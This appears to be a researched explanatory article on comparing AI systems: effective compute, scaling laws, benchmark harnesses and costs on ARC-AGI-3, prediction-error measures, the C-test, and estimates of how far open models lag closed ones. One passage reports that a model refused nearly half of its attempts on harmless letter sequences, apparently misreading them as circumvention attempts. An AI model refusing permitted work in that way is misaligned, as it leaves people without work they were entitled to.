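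General progress during the five months between the releases explains little of this. Methods that improve tenfold a year improve by a factor of 2.6 in five months, and at fiftyfold a year the factor is about 5. Some of the remainder probably reflects an unusually inefficient training run at xAI. GPT-5 took 16 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored 3.5 points higher, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was only about 6.5 times as efficient.

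Training compute estimates can also be too low when a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation, because they usually count only the smaller model's training. Part of an apparent efficiency gain may then come from compute that someone else used for the larger model.

The regression does not show such a large advantage for DeepSeek. In its data, which end nine months before DeepSeek-V3.2 came out, DeepSeek's models are only 2.3 times as efficient as those of small developers, while xAI's are about 13 times as efficient. A company's past efficiency is apparently a poor predictor of its next model's efficiency, particularly after a change in methods as large as the move to reasoning. Compute still matters, because xAI could in principle adopt more efficient methods and use them with its larger budget, which would restore most of the hundredfold advantage.

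### From compute to copies, speed and quality

Benchmark points don't measure what a developer could do with a lead in effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, tries to describe such a lead in terms of a workforce. For AI systems that already match the best human professionals, he suggests that each tenfold increase in effective compute from better software could give a developer three times as many copies, each working 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better at its profession.

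A standard deviation measures how much people differ. In a profession of 2 million people whose ability follows a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th. At four they rank 63rd, and at five they are slightly better than anyone in the field.

Applied to a gap between two developers, the conversion gives these results:

| Gap in effective compute | Copies | Speed | Quality of each copy |
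|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 times | 1.25 times | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 100 times | 9 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 standard deviations |
| 1,000 times | 27 times | 2 times | 3.6 standard deviations |
| 1,000,000 times | 730 times | 3.8 times | 7.2 standard deviations |

A developer could also use the gain differently, for example by putting all of it into making models smarter or all of it into reducing the computing power they need to run. The options also depend on where the lead comes from. Better software can reduce the computing power a model needs to run, but a developer who gets ten times the effective compute by training with more chips will usually end up with a larger model. That model takes about three times as much computing power to run, so the developer would need more chips to run even the same number of copies.

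Greenblatt's main example is an increase of six orders of magnitude, his median guess for the first year after AI fully automates AI research. He supposes that a company starts with 20,000 copies of an AI, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and working at 50 times human speed, which would be equivalent to a million researchers. After this increase, and with some rounding up, he arrives at 20 million copies working at 200 times human speed, or the equivalent of 4 billion workers. Each would be about six standard deviations better than the best human, which is one standard deviation more than the gap between the best human and the median professional.

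His estimate of quality rests on a few comparisons between models. The oldest is between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. It scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and 0.5 higher on the reading and mathematics sections of the SAT. The gains were 1.0 and 1.4 on the two parts of the GRE, a test for graduate school, and 1.9 on a calculus exam. The average gain is 1.2 standard deviations, or between 0.8 and 1.2 for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

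He also compared three OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. He found that each was about one standard deviation better than the last on both Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and he thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was similar.

The second comparison is weaker evidence than the first, because the tenfold increases were probably in reinforcement learning alone, as Greenblatt acknowledges in a footnote. If reinforcement learning was 1% of a model's training compute, increasing it tenfold would raise the total by 9%. Gaining one standard deviation from that increase would be a far higher return than 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, and such a high return could not continue once reinforcement learning took up most of the budget.

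Two other comparisons suggest higher returns. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 steps of 12%, so simple extrapolation gives 6 standard deviations. After allowing for various differences between brains and models, the estimated range is 2 to 6. During one training run, AlphaGo Zero rose from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to above the best with less than three times the compute, which implies about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and without search the gain might be closer to one standard deviation.

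Greenblatt calls the essay more speculative and confusing than his usual work, and puts "huge error bars" on the figure of 1.2. His biggest doubt is about what happens beyond the human range. The bell curve describes differences between people, and he thinks human variation probably ends seven to nine standard deviations above the median, but his example goes up to eleven.

He also considered a conversion based on rank, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves a system's rank among human professionals twentyfold. After six such increases, a system would be as good as the best professional from a million Earths, which is only about seven standard deviations above the median. He prefers the version with standard deviations because Go programs seem to have passed the best humans by more than the rank version allows. The two versions fit much of the evidence from within the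 human range about equally well, but they differ by four standard deviations after six tenfold increases.

The value of a standard deviation also varies by field. In AI research, the best people seem to accomplish far more than the typical professional. If each standard deviation doubled what a researcher accomplishes, a gain of 1.2 standard deviations would multiply it by 2.3, and a thousandfold gap in effective compute, or 3.6 standard deviations, would make each copy 12 times as productive. In a field where even the best people can do little more than competent ones, the same 3.6 standard deviations might add almost nothing to productivity. Greenblatt thinks returns could also diminish sharply just beyond the human range, even in fields where they don't diminish sharply within it.

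### Diminishing returns

The usual argument that large leads in compute buy little comes from scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training compute grows:

loss = *E* + *K* × compute^(−*κ*).

*E* is the unavoidable part of the loss, *K* is a constant, and *κ* is a small positive number. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) explains that the compute needed for further progress grows rapidly as the loss approaches *E*. Halving the avoidable part takes 2^(1/*κ*) times as much compute.

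A small difference in *κ* greatly changes how much compute an improvement takes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known estimate of about 0.154, which means that halving the avoidable loss takes 90 times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 in their small Transformers, which raises the figure to about 1,700 times. They attribute part of the difference between such estimates to the choice of text and how it is divided into tokens. *The Race to Efficiency* (2025) gives an example with an exponent of 0.048, in which reducing the loss from 1.0 to 0.68 takes 3,000 times the compute.

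Benchmark scores also improve more slowly near the top. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro and finds that, for the largest models, ten times the compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points. But the curve levels off near 95%, so for a model that scores 90%, a 2-point gain is 40% of the 5 points remaining.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of the advantage of the biggest spenders. They compare a leader that increases its spending exponentially with a follower on a fixed budget. The follower still benefits from better chips and shared methods, so its effective compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly. Both approach the same minimum loss, so the difference between their losses shrinks towards zero.

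Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, later showed that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. If the measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the gap always shrinks to zero eventually. If it has no limit, the gap generally persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Suppose two systems both fail 10% of tasks at first, and their error rates fall as compute^(−0.154). The leader's effective compute grows thirtyfold a year and the follower's tenfold.

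| Year | Gap in effective compute | Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 5.9% | 7.0% | 1.1 points | 1.2 |
| 3 | 27 times | 2.1% | 3.5% | 1.4 points | 1.7 |
| 10 | 59,000 times | 0.05% | 0.29% | 0.2 points | 5.4 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion times | 0.0003% | 0.008% | 0.008 points | 30 |

The difference in success rates rises for a few years and then disappears, while the ratio of error rates keeps growing. Which measure matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and will eventually find the two systems equally good. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible and will always prefer the leader's system. Both effects appear in chess, where the strongest engines keep improving against each other, although an engine on a cheap phone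 already beats any human.

Even the ratio of error rates grows much more slowly than the gap in compute. With this exponent, a thousandfold difference in error rates would require a gap of more than 19 orders of magnitude in effective compute. If capability followed this law, no plausible lead in compute would make one system a thousand times as reliable as another.

However, time horizons have grown far too fast for that. If any error ruins a task, the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate per step. GPT-5's horizon is 61 times GPT-4's, so with an exponent of 0.154, GPT-5 would have needed about 400 billion times GPT-4's effective compute. The gap in their ECI scores suggests it had about 400 times as much.

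A likely reason for the discrepancy is that scaling laws describe how well models predict ordinary text, whereas recent training directly rewards them for completing long tasks, and the models have learned to correct some of their own mistakes. Time horizons have therefore grown much more with effective compute than the scaling law for loss implies, at least on tasks that a computer can score.

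## Why are systems of different designs hard to compare?

Ratings, benchmark scores and time horizons compare two systems fairly only when both attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, which is hard to arrange. The software around a model and the amount its operator spends on each answer can change its score by tens of percentage points, and some systems have no test in common.

### One model, two scores

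When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model received two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

The score rewards efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level of a game:

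score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A system that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists results at six levels of reasoning effort. This setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

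| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

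The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so the model can reuse earlier work. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took just over a quarter of the time.

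ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison between companies. The adapter score measures how well a model does with the features built for it.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can create an enormous gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9%, and many news reports set it beside the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. If we treat the scores as success rates, Astra's odds of success appear to be about 12,000 times Sol's. With both models in the Standard harness, they are 20 times Sol's. The larger ratio also depends heavily on the effort setting. At maximum effort, where Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter, it falls to about 830.

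### Is a neutral harness neutral?

A shared interface is fair only if it handicaps all models equally. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official harness did not. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning.

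With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's new score with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the previous record holder. OpenAI ran its test on the public games, while the official scores come from hidden ones. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% on the hidden ones. If the new settings also roughly tripled the hidden score, it would be about 22%, still below Opus 5's score.

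François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that general settings available to all of a company's customers are acceptable, but software made for the benchmark is not. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he accepts if testers report the settings and the cost.

In a test with Duke University, the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score largely reflects what the harness's builders knew about the game, which is a good reason to exclude custom software. Retained reasoning contains no such knowledge, so the adapter score is better evidence of what a customer can get from Astra, though it is poor evidence of Astra's lead over a model tested without equivalent features.

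Harnesses also affect scores on much simpler tests. According to *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), evaluators reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's early LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, because they used different harnesses.

### What a score costs

A reasoning model can use more or less computation on each problem, so its score varies with the cost per task, and which of two models is ahead can depend on how much is spent. Suppose one model scores 40% at $1 per task and gains 5 points with every tenfold increase in spending, while another scores 30% at $1 and gains 15. The first model leads by 10 points at $1 per task, the two tie at $10, and the second leads by 10 points at $100.

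Whether Astra ranks above or below Opus 5 depends on Astra's effort setting. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, at a cost of $38,166, and 38.6% at medium effort, at a cost of $48,090. Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

But more thinking did not always cost more. Astra's run at maximum effort had the highest Standard score and was also the cheapest, probably because a model that thinks longer before each move wastes fewer moves. Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as it did at low effort. Some of this unevenness may be chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run instead of averaging several. All twelve of Astra's runs also exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

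The choice of budget matters even more when comparisons include cheap specialised systems. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. The winner of that year's competition scored 24% at $0.20, so the commercial model cost eleven times as much per task. Opus 5 has since reached 90.4%, but a ranking by score alone would still not show such differences in price.

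Prices are an imperfect measure of computation too, because ARC Prize uses retail prices, which include each company's profit margin. Comparisons with people are even harder. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the electricity to power a brain for that long would cost 0.067 cents. The human's cost is therefore about 19,000 times higher if we count pay instead of electricity.

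Many published studies leave out the settings needed to place a result on such a curve. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. Only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

### Comparing prediction error

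Prediction error is also hard to compare across systems, even though measuring it requires no harness, games or long reasoning. A model's loss is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions on the same text.

Take a passage of 1,000 bytes, or roughly 170 English words. Model A splits it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 per token. Model B splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 2.3. B looks worse, but its total error is 460, compared with 500 for A. The usual correction divides the total by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for both models:

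bits per byte = (loss per token × tokens) / (0.693 × bytes).

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and converts the loss to bits. A needs 0.72 bits per byte and B needs 0.66, so B is the better predictor.

A ratio of bits-per-byte figures is not a ratio of ability, even though the scale has a true zero at perfect prediction. A's figure is only 9% higher than B's, but the probability that B assigns to the whole passage is e⁴⁰ times as high as A's, or about 17 orders of magnitude higher. Someone who used both models might not notice any difference.

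The correction leaves several problems unsolved. A model predicts a passage better if its training data contained that passage or similar ones, so the ranking depends on the choice of text. The result also depends on how much earlier text the model can see. Batzner and colleagues found that a related measure, perplexity, varies with the software that calculates it. Training a model to follow instructions often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text but much more useful. Many companies also do not publish the probabilities outsiders need for the calculation.

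Even if all of these problems were solved, the average would still weight every bit equally. Predicting the last digit of a calculation requires doing the calculation, while choosing between "big" and "large" hardly matters, but both can add the same amount to the error.

### Systems with few tests in common

Some AI systems do not predict text, such as chess engines and models that predict a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. A language model can attempt chess if someone writes out the moves, but a chess engine cannot attempt a law exam. An evaluator could give the engine zero for law, but the overall ranking would then depend entirely on how much weight each test receives.

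Suppose a language model scores 60 in law and 20 in chess, and a chess engine scores 0 and 100. With equal weights, the engine leads by 50 to 40. If law counts twice as much, the language model leads by 47 to 33. The ECI avoids this case because a chess engine has too few benchmark scores to be included.

Sometimes a specialised system and a general one can take the same test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes networks with only 7 million parameters that performed competitively on ARC puzzles without any training on general text. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters, so a tie on the puzzles would show that the small network is very efficient at this kind of problem, but not how the two compare on other tasks.

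Language models at least take many of the same tests, but they have strengths in different fields, so researchers have built versions of the ECI that include several abilities. The models' ranking can change even between tests of the same kind. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models, which scored around 20%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that on Witness, a private test of the same type, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3.

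### Leaked and faulty questions

One possible explanation is that Opus 5 was familiar with the format. Anthropic developed the model after ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games without using the actual ones. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

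Exposure to the test questions can distort a comparison. In 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compared scores on public puzzles with scores on hidden ones. On the public puzzles, a program called icecuber scored 39% and a system by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42%. On the hidden puzzles, icecuber scored 17% and Greenblatt's system scored 43%. The hidden puzzles were harder, which explains part of icecuber's drop but not why Greenblatt's system didn't drop too.

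Hidden questions are not completely secret either, because ARC Prize has to send them to a company's computers to test its commercial model. ARC Prize requires companies not to keep the questions, releases new versions of the benchmark roughly every year, and watches whether the difference between public and hidden scores changes, but it acknowledges that some questions may still leak.

Faulty questions mainly hide gaps between strong systems. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%. If one system is right on 99.9% of the questions and another on 90%, the first system's true odds of success are 111 times the second's. But if neither system gives any of the key's wrong answers, they score 94.9% and 85.5%, and the ratio of their odds appears to be about 3.

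A question can also be faulty because it has two good answers. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives the example of the sequence a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if each letter appears one more time than the one before, but d if every letter after the first appears twice. He had an AI model write 151 sequences for a new test and checked them. For 44 of them, a model following the intended rule did not consistently produce the sequence. Of the other 107, 36 also fit another rule that was about as simple, so fewer than half of the 151 sequences were sound.

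The choice of scoring rule also affects the measured gap between systems. One test asks for the next five terms of a sequence and gives credit only if all five are right. If one system gets each term right 90% of the time and another 80%, their chances of a perfect answer are 59% and 33%, assuming the errors are independent. The first system's expected score is therefore 1.8 times the second's, but it would be only 1.1 times if each correct term earned partial credit.

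How we score repeated attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. Each model had three attempts at every sequence. If one success is enough to count a sequence as solved, Claude Haiku 4.5 solves 35% of sequences and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solves 31%. If all three attempts must succeed, Claude Haiku 4.5 falls to 28%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stays at 31%.

### A test that does not depend on design

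Some researchers have tried to define difficulty without referring to any particular kind of test-taker. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring a system by its average performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Nobody can calculate this average exactly, and the weights depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

Hernández-Orallo belongs to the same tradition, which draws on algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly an object can be fully described. In 1998 he and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test, in which tiny computer programs generated sequences of letters. His 2026 version, C-test ONE, replaces the programs with descriptions in ordinary English.

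One sequence cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. It begins "1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday", and each model sees the first 13 terms, which include only four of the five tastes. The next term is "umami", but the most common wrong answer was "sweet", which restarts the list of tastes.

The difficulty of a sequence is the cost, in bits, of helping a *reference model* to continue it:

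difficulty = −log₂(probability of the cheapest hint that works) + log₂(tokens used).

The reference model itself supplies the probability, given the terms already shown. In the Michelin example, the hint "5 basic tastes" was enough for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The hint accounted for 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens the model then used added 10.2, for a total of 41.8 bits.

The logarithms come from a theorem by Leonid Levin about searching for an unknown program. Finding the program takes at most about 2^(its length in bits) × its running time, and the logarithm of this product is the length plus the logarithm of the running time. Each extra bit of difficulty therefore doubles the maximum search time.

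This definition lets a weak model set questions for a strong one, because the weak model only has to follow a hint that the strong one doesn't get. The main test consists of the 51 sequences, out of 71 sound ones, that Qwen3-14B could continue with a suitable hint. Twelve language models took this test, and their success rates were clearly lower on harder sequences, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Across the ten models that also have an ECI score, ability and ECI score had a correlation of 0.87.

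Hernández-Orallo presents ability in bits as a ratio scale. If he is right, changing the reference model should only change the unit, like converting metres to feet. He tried three reference models, and the resulting abilities were close to proportional. But a ratio of abilities is very different from a ratio of search effort, as a comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash shows. Each ability below is the midpoint between the difficulties at which the model's fitted success rate is two-thirds and one-third.

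| Reference model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ratio of abilities | Ratio of search effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 151.5 bits | 142.0 bits | 1.07 | about 700 |
| Qwen3-14B | 159.5 bits | 143.5 bits | 1.11 | about 65,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 238.5 bits | 205.0 bits | 1.16 | about 12 billion |

The ratio of abilities hardly changes, while the ratio of search effort varies by seven orders of magnitude. The last row is also an extrapolation, because the hardest sequence on that scale has 190 bits. The test therefore supports the claim that Sol is about 10% ahead in bits, but not that it is thousands of times ahead in search effort.

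The evidence for the scale is still thin. Only ten sequences have a difficulty above 190 bits on the main scale. Sol solved two of them on most attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 3% to 56%. The number of characters in the original description of each sequence predicted success nearly as well as the full formula, with a correlation of −0.68, though it did worse among the hardest sequences. Hernández-Orallo also concedes that the time term added almost nothing. He acknowledges that a reference model's own scale fits its answers better than another model's scale does, so he did not rank the reference models with the others.

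Refusals and token limits again made scores hard to compare. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 attempts, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified strange sequences as attempts to get around them. Hernández-Orallo switched to a version that passes refused requests to another model. That model supplied about two-fifths of the answers, so the score reflects both models. Opus 5 refused less often but sometimes ran out of tokens. With partial credit, it scored 61.6% when missing answers counted as failures, behind Sol's 65.7%, and 67.3% when missing answers were excluded.

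The test also depends partly on a system's design. All its questions are sequences of English terms, mostly from Western culture, so a chess engine or a protein model could not take it. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to small games. He also proposes checking whether ability in bits rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used for training and for answering, which would connect the unit to something outside the test.

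## How far apart are the leading systems now?

The gap between leading AI systems is usually expressed in months. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters, between January and May 2026. The average gap on Epoch's index, the ECI, was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Other estimates of the lag from 2026 range from six weeks to eight months.

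The leading American companies are closer to each other. In Epoch AI's table from May, OpenAI's best model had 159.4 points, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's best public model 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. The gap between first and fourth is 4.3 points, or less than four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The interval around each score is wider than that gap, so the order is uncertain.

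### How to count the months

A *lag* is the time between the leader reaching a capability level and a follower reaching it. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, so estimating it requires a forecast.

Measuring even the backward-looking gap requires choices, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. Suppose the leader releases a model with 140 points on 1 January, one with 150 on 1 May and one with 160 on 1 August. The follower then releases a model with 146 points on 1 September.

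| Where to start counting | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the best leading model that the follower beats | 1 January | 8 months |
| Release of the first leading model that beats the follower | 1 May | 4 months |
| Interpolation between those two | mid-March | 5.6 months |
| Last day on which the leading model was not significantly better | 31 July | 1 month |

If the difference between 146 and 150 is within the margin of error, as assumed in the last row, the leader was clearly ahead only after its third release.

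Epoch AI's four-month estimate uses a rule of this last kind. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last day on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To test significance, it drew many random samples of the benchmark scores and refitted the index to each. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, it counted as level. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose from four months to six.

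CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier when it came out in April 2026, counting from the August 2025 release of GPT-5, its nearest match. But GPT-5 stayed close to the frontier for some time. If we count from 18 November 2025, when Google released the clearly stronger Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro was only about five months behind. The choice of starting date doesn't fully account for the eight-month estimate, though, because CAISI's trend lines for American and Chinese models are also about eight months apart.

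The measured lag also depends on whether it is calculated every day or only on release days. A follower's lag usually grows by a day every day until it releases something better. Epoch AI's daily average includes these waiting periods, while a figure calculated on the day of a release leaves them out.

### Why the estimates disagree

Several other people and organisations have estimated lags in 2026. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each record-setting open model with the earliest closed model that had the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted weighted average of benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, based on METR's time horizons. For cybersecurity, Barry gives an estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind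 on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, and The Decoder reports one from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Follower | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | CAISI's benchmarks | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI's benchmarks | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
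| Kimi K3 (July) | ECI, preliminary | 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 months | scaling01 |
| Open-weight models | Time horizons | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight models | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

For all three models with two general estimates, the lag on the Artificial Analysis index is much shorter. The choice of benchmarks probably explains most of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, but 33 to 39 points behind on the other three: ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles, a set of hacking challenges, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. None of these three appeared in DeepSeek's own report, which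 implied a lag of about two months.

Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models are more likely to train for public benchmarks. This may be part of the reason, since PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used are both private. But the hacking challenges are public and showed the largest difference, so DeepSeek's model was probably also weaker at hacking.

The measured gap between leading systems depends heavily on the tests used, as a change to Artificial Analysis's index in October showed. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, private questions or hidden answers now account for 60% of the weight, and practical tasks for AI agents count for much more than before. With these changes, the leading closed model's advantage over the best open one went from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open,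 although its developer had not yet released the parameters. The best model that people could already download was 26 points behind the leading closed model.

Also in October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a gap that Bloomberg Intelligence had calculated from scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. On the new Artificial Analysis index, the same DeepSeek model scored 32 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. A 3% difference between two scores near the top of one test is therefore a poor measure of the gap between the models.

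The Chinese company Moonshot AI drew the most attention when it announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) sums up the reaction. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested either vision or work as an agent, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or how well the model handles very long texts. From early results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, which put the model between two OpenAI models from February and March. The 90% interval, from 153.9 to 158.2, spans nearly four months of progress. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the model was six months behind overall, and at least four months behind.

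Kimi K3 also benefited from the timing of the comparison. It came out one week after GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Fable 5, and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

Estimates also differ in which models they compare. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Its average lag for open-weight models from January 2023 to October 2025 was only three months, probably in part because Meta, an American company, released many of the strong open models in that period.

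An open model can also be too large for most people to run. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes. In Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top score on the older Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below it. The open models that someone with one chip can run are much more than four months behind.

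The gap has probably widened since the summer. On the new version of the index, the best Chinese model was 12 points behind in late October. By late November it was 18 points behind, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The article suggests the lag could reach nine months, but it treats Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months as general, although that estimate covers only cybersecurity.

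### From months to ratios

If a quantity grows by a steady factor each year and the follower is on the same path as the leader, we can convert a lag to a ratio:

ratio = (yearly growth factor)^(lag in years).

If time horizons double every four months, a system with a four-month lead has a time horizon twice as long as its follower's. The table also shows the gap in ECI points, assuming scores rise 14 points a year, and in effective compute, assuming each tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points.

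| Lag | Ratio of time horizons | ECI points | Ratio of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 months | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| 14 months | 11 | 16 | 65 |
| 40 months | 1,000 | 47 | 150,000 |

Most current estimates of the lag therefore imply that the leading systems' time horizons are two to four times as long as those of the systems behind them. Even the longest lag on record for Chinese models, 14 months, would make the leaders' time horizons only 11 times as long at today's pace. A thousandfold gap in effective compute would require a lag of about two years, though this depends on how many points extra compute adds to a model's score, which is uncertain.

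Converting a lag into a ratio is less reliable when the two groups improve at different rates. Mozilla estimates that the horizons of closed models double every 5.5 months and those of open models every 3.9 months. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lag corresponds to a ratio of 1.7, which would shrink if both trends continued.

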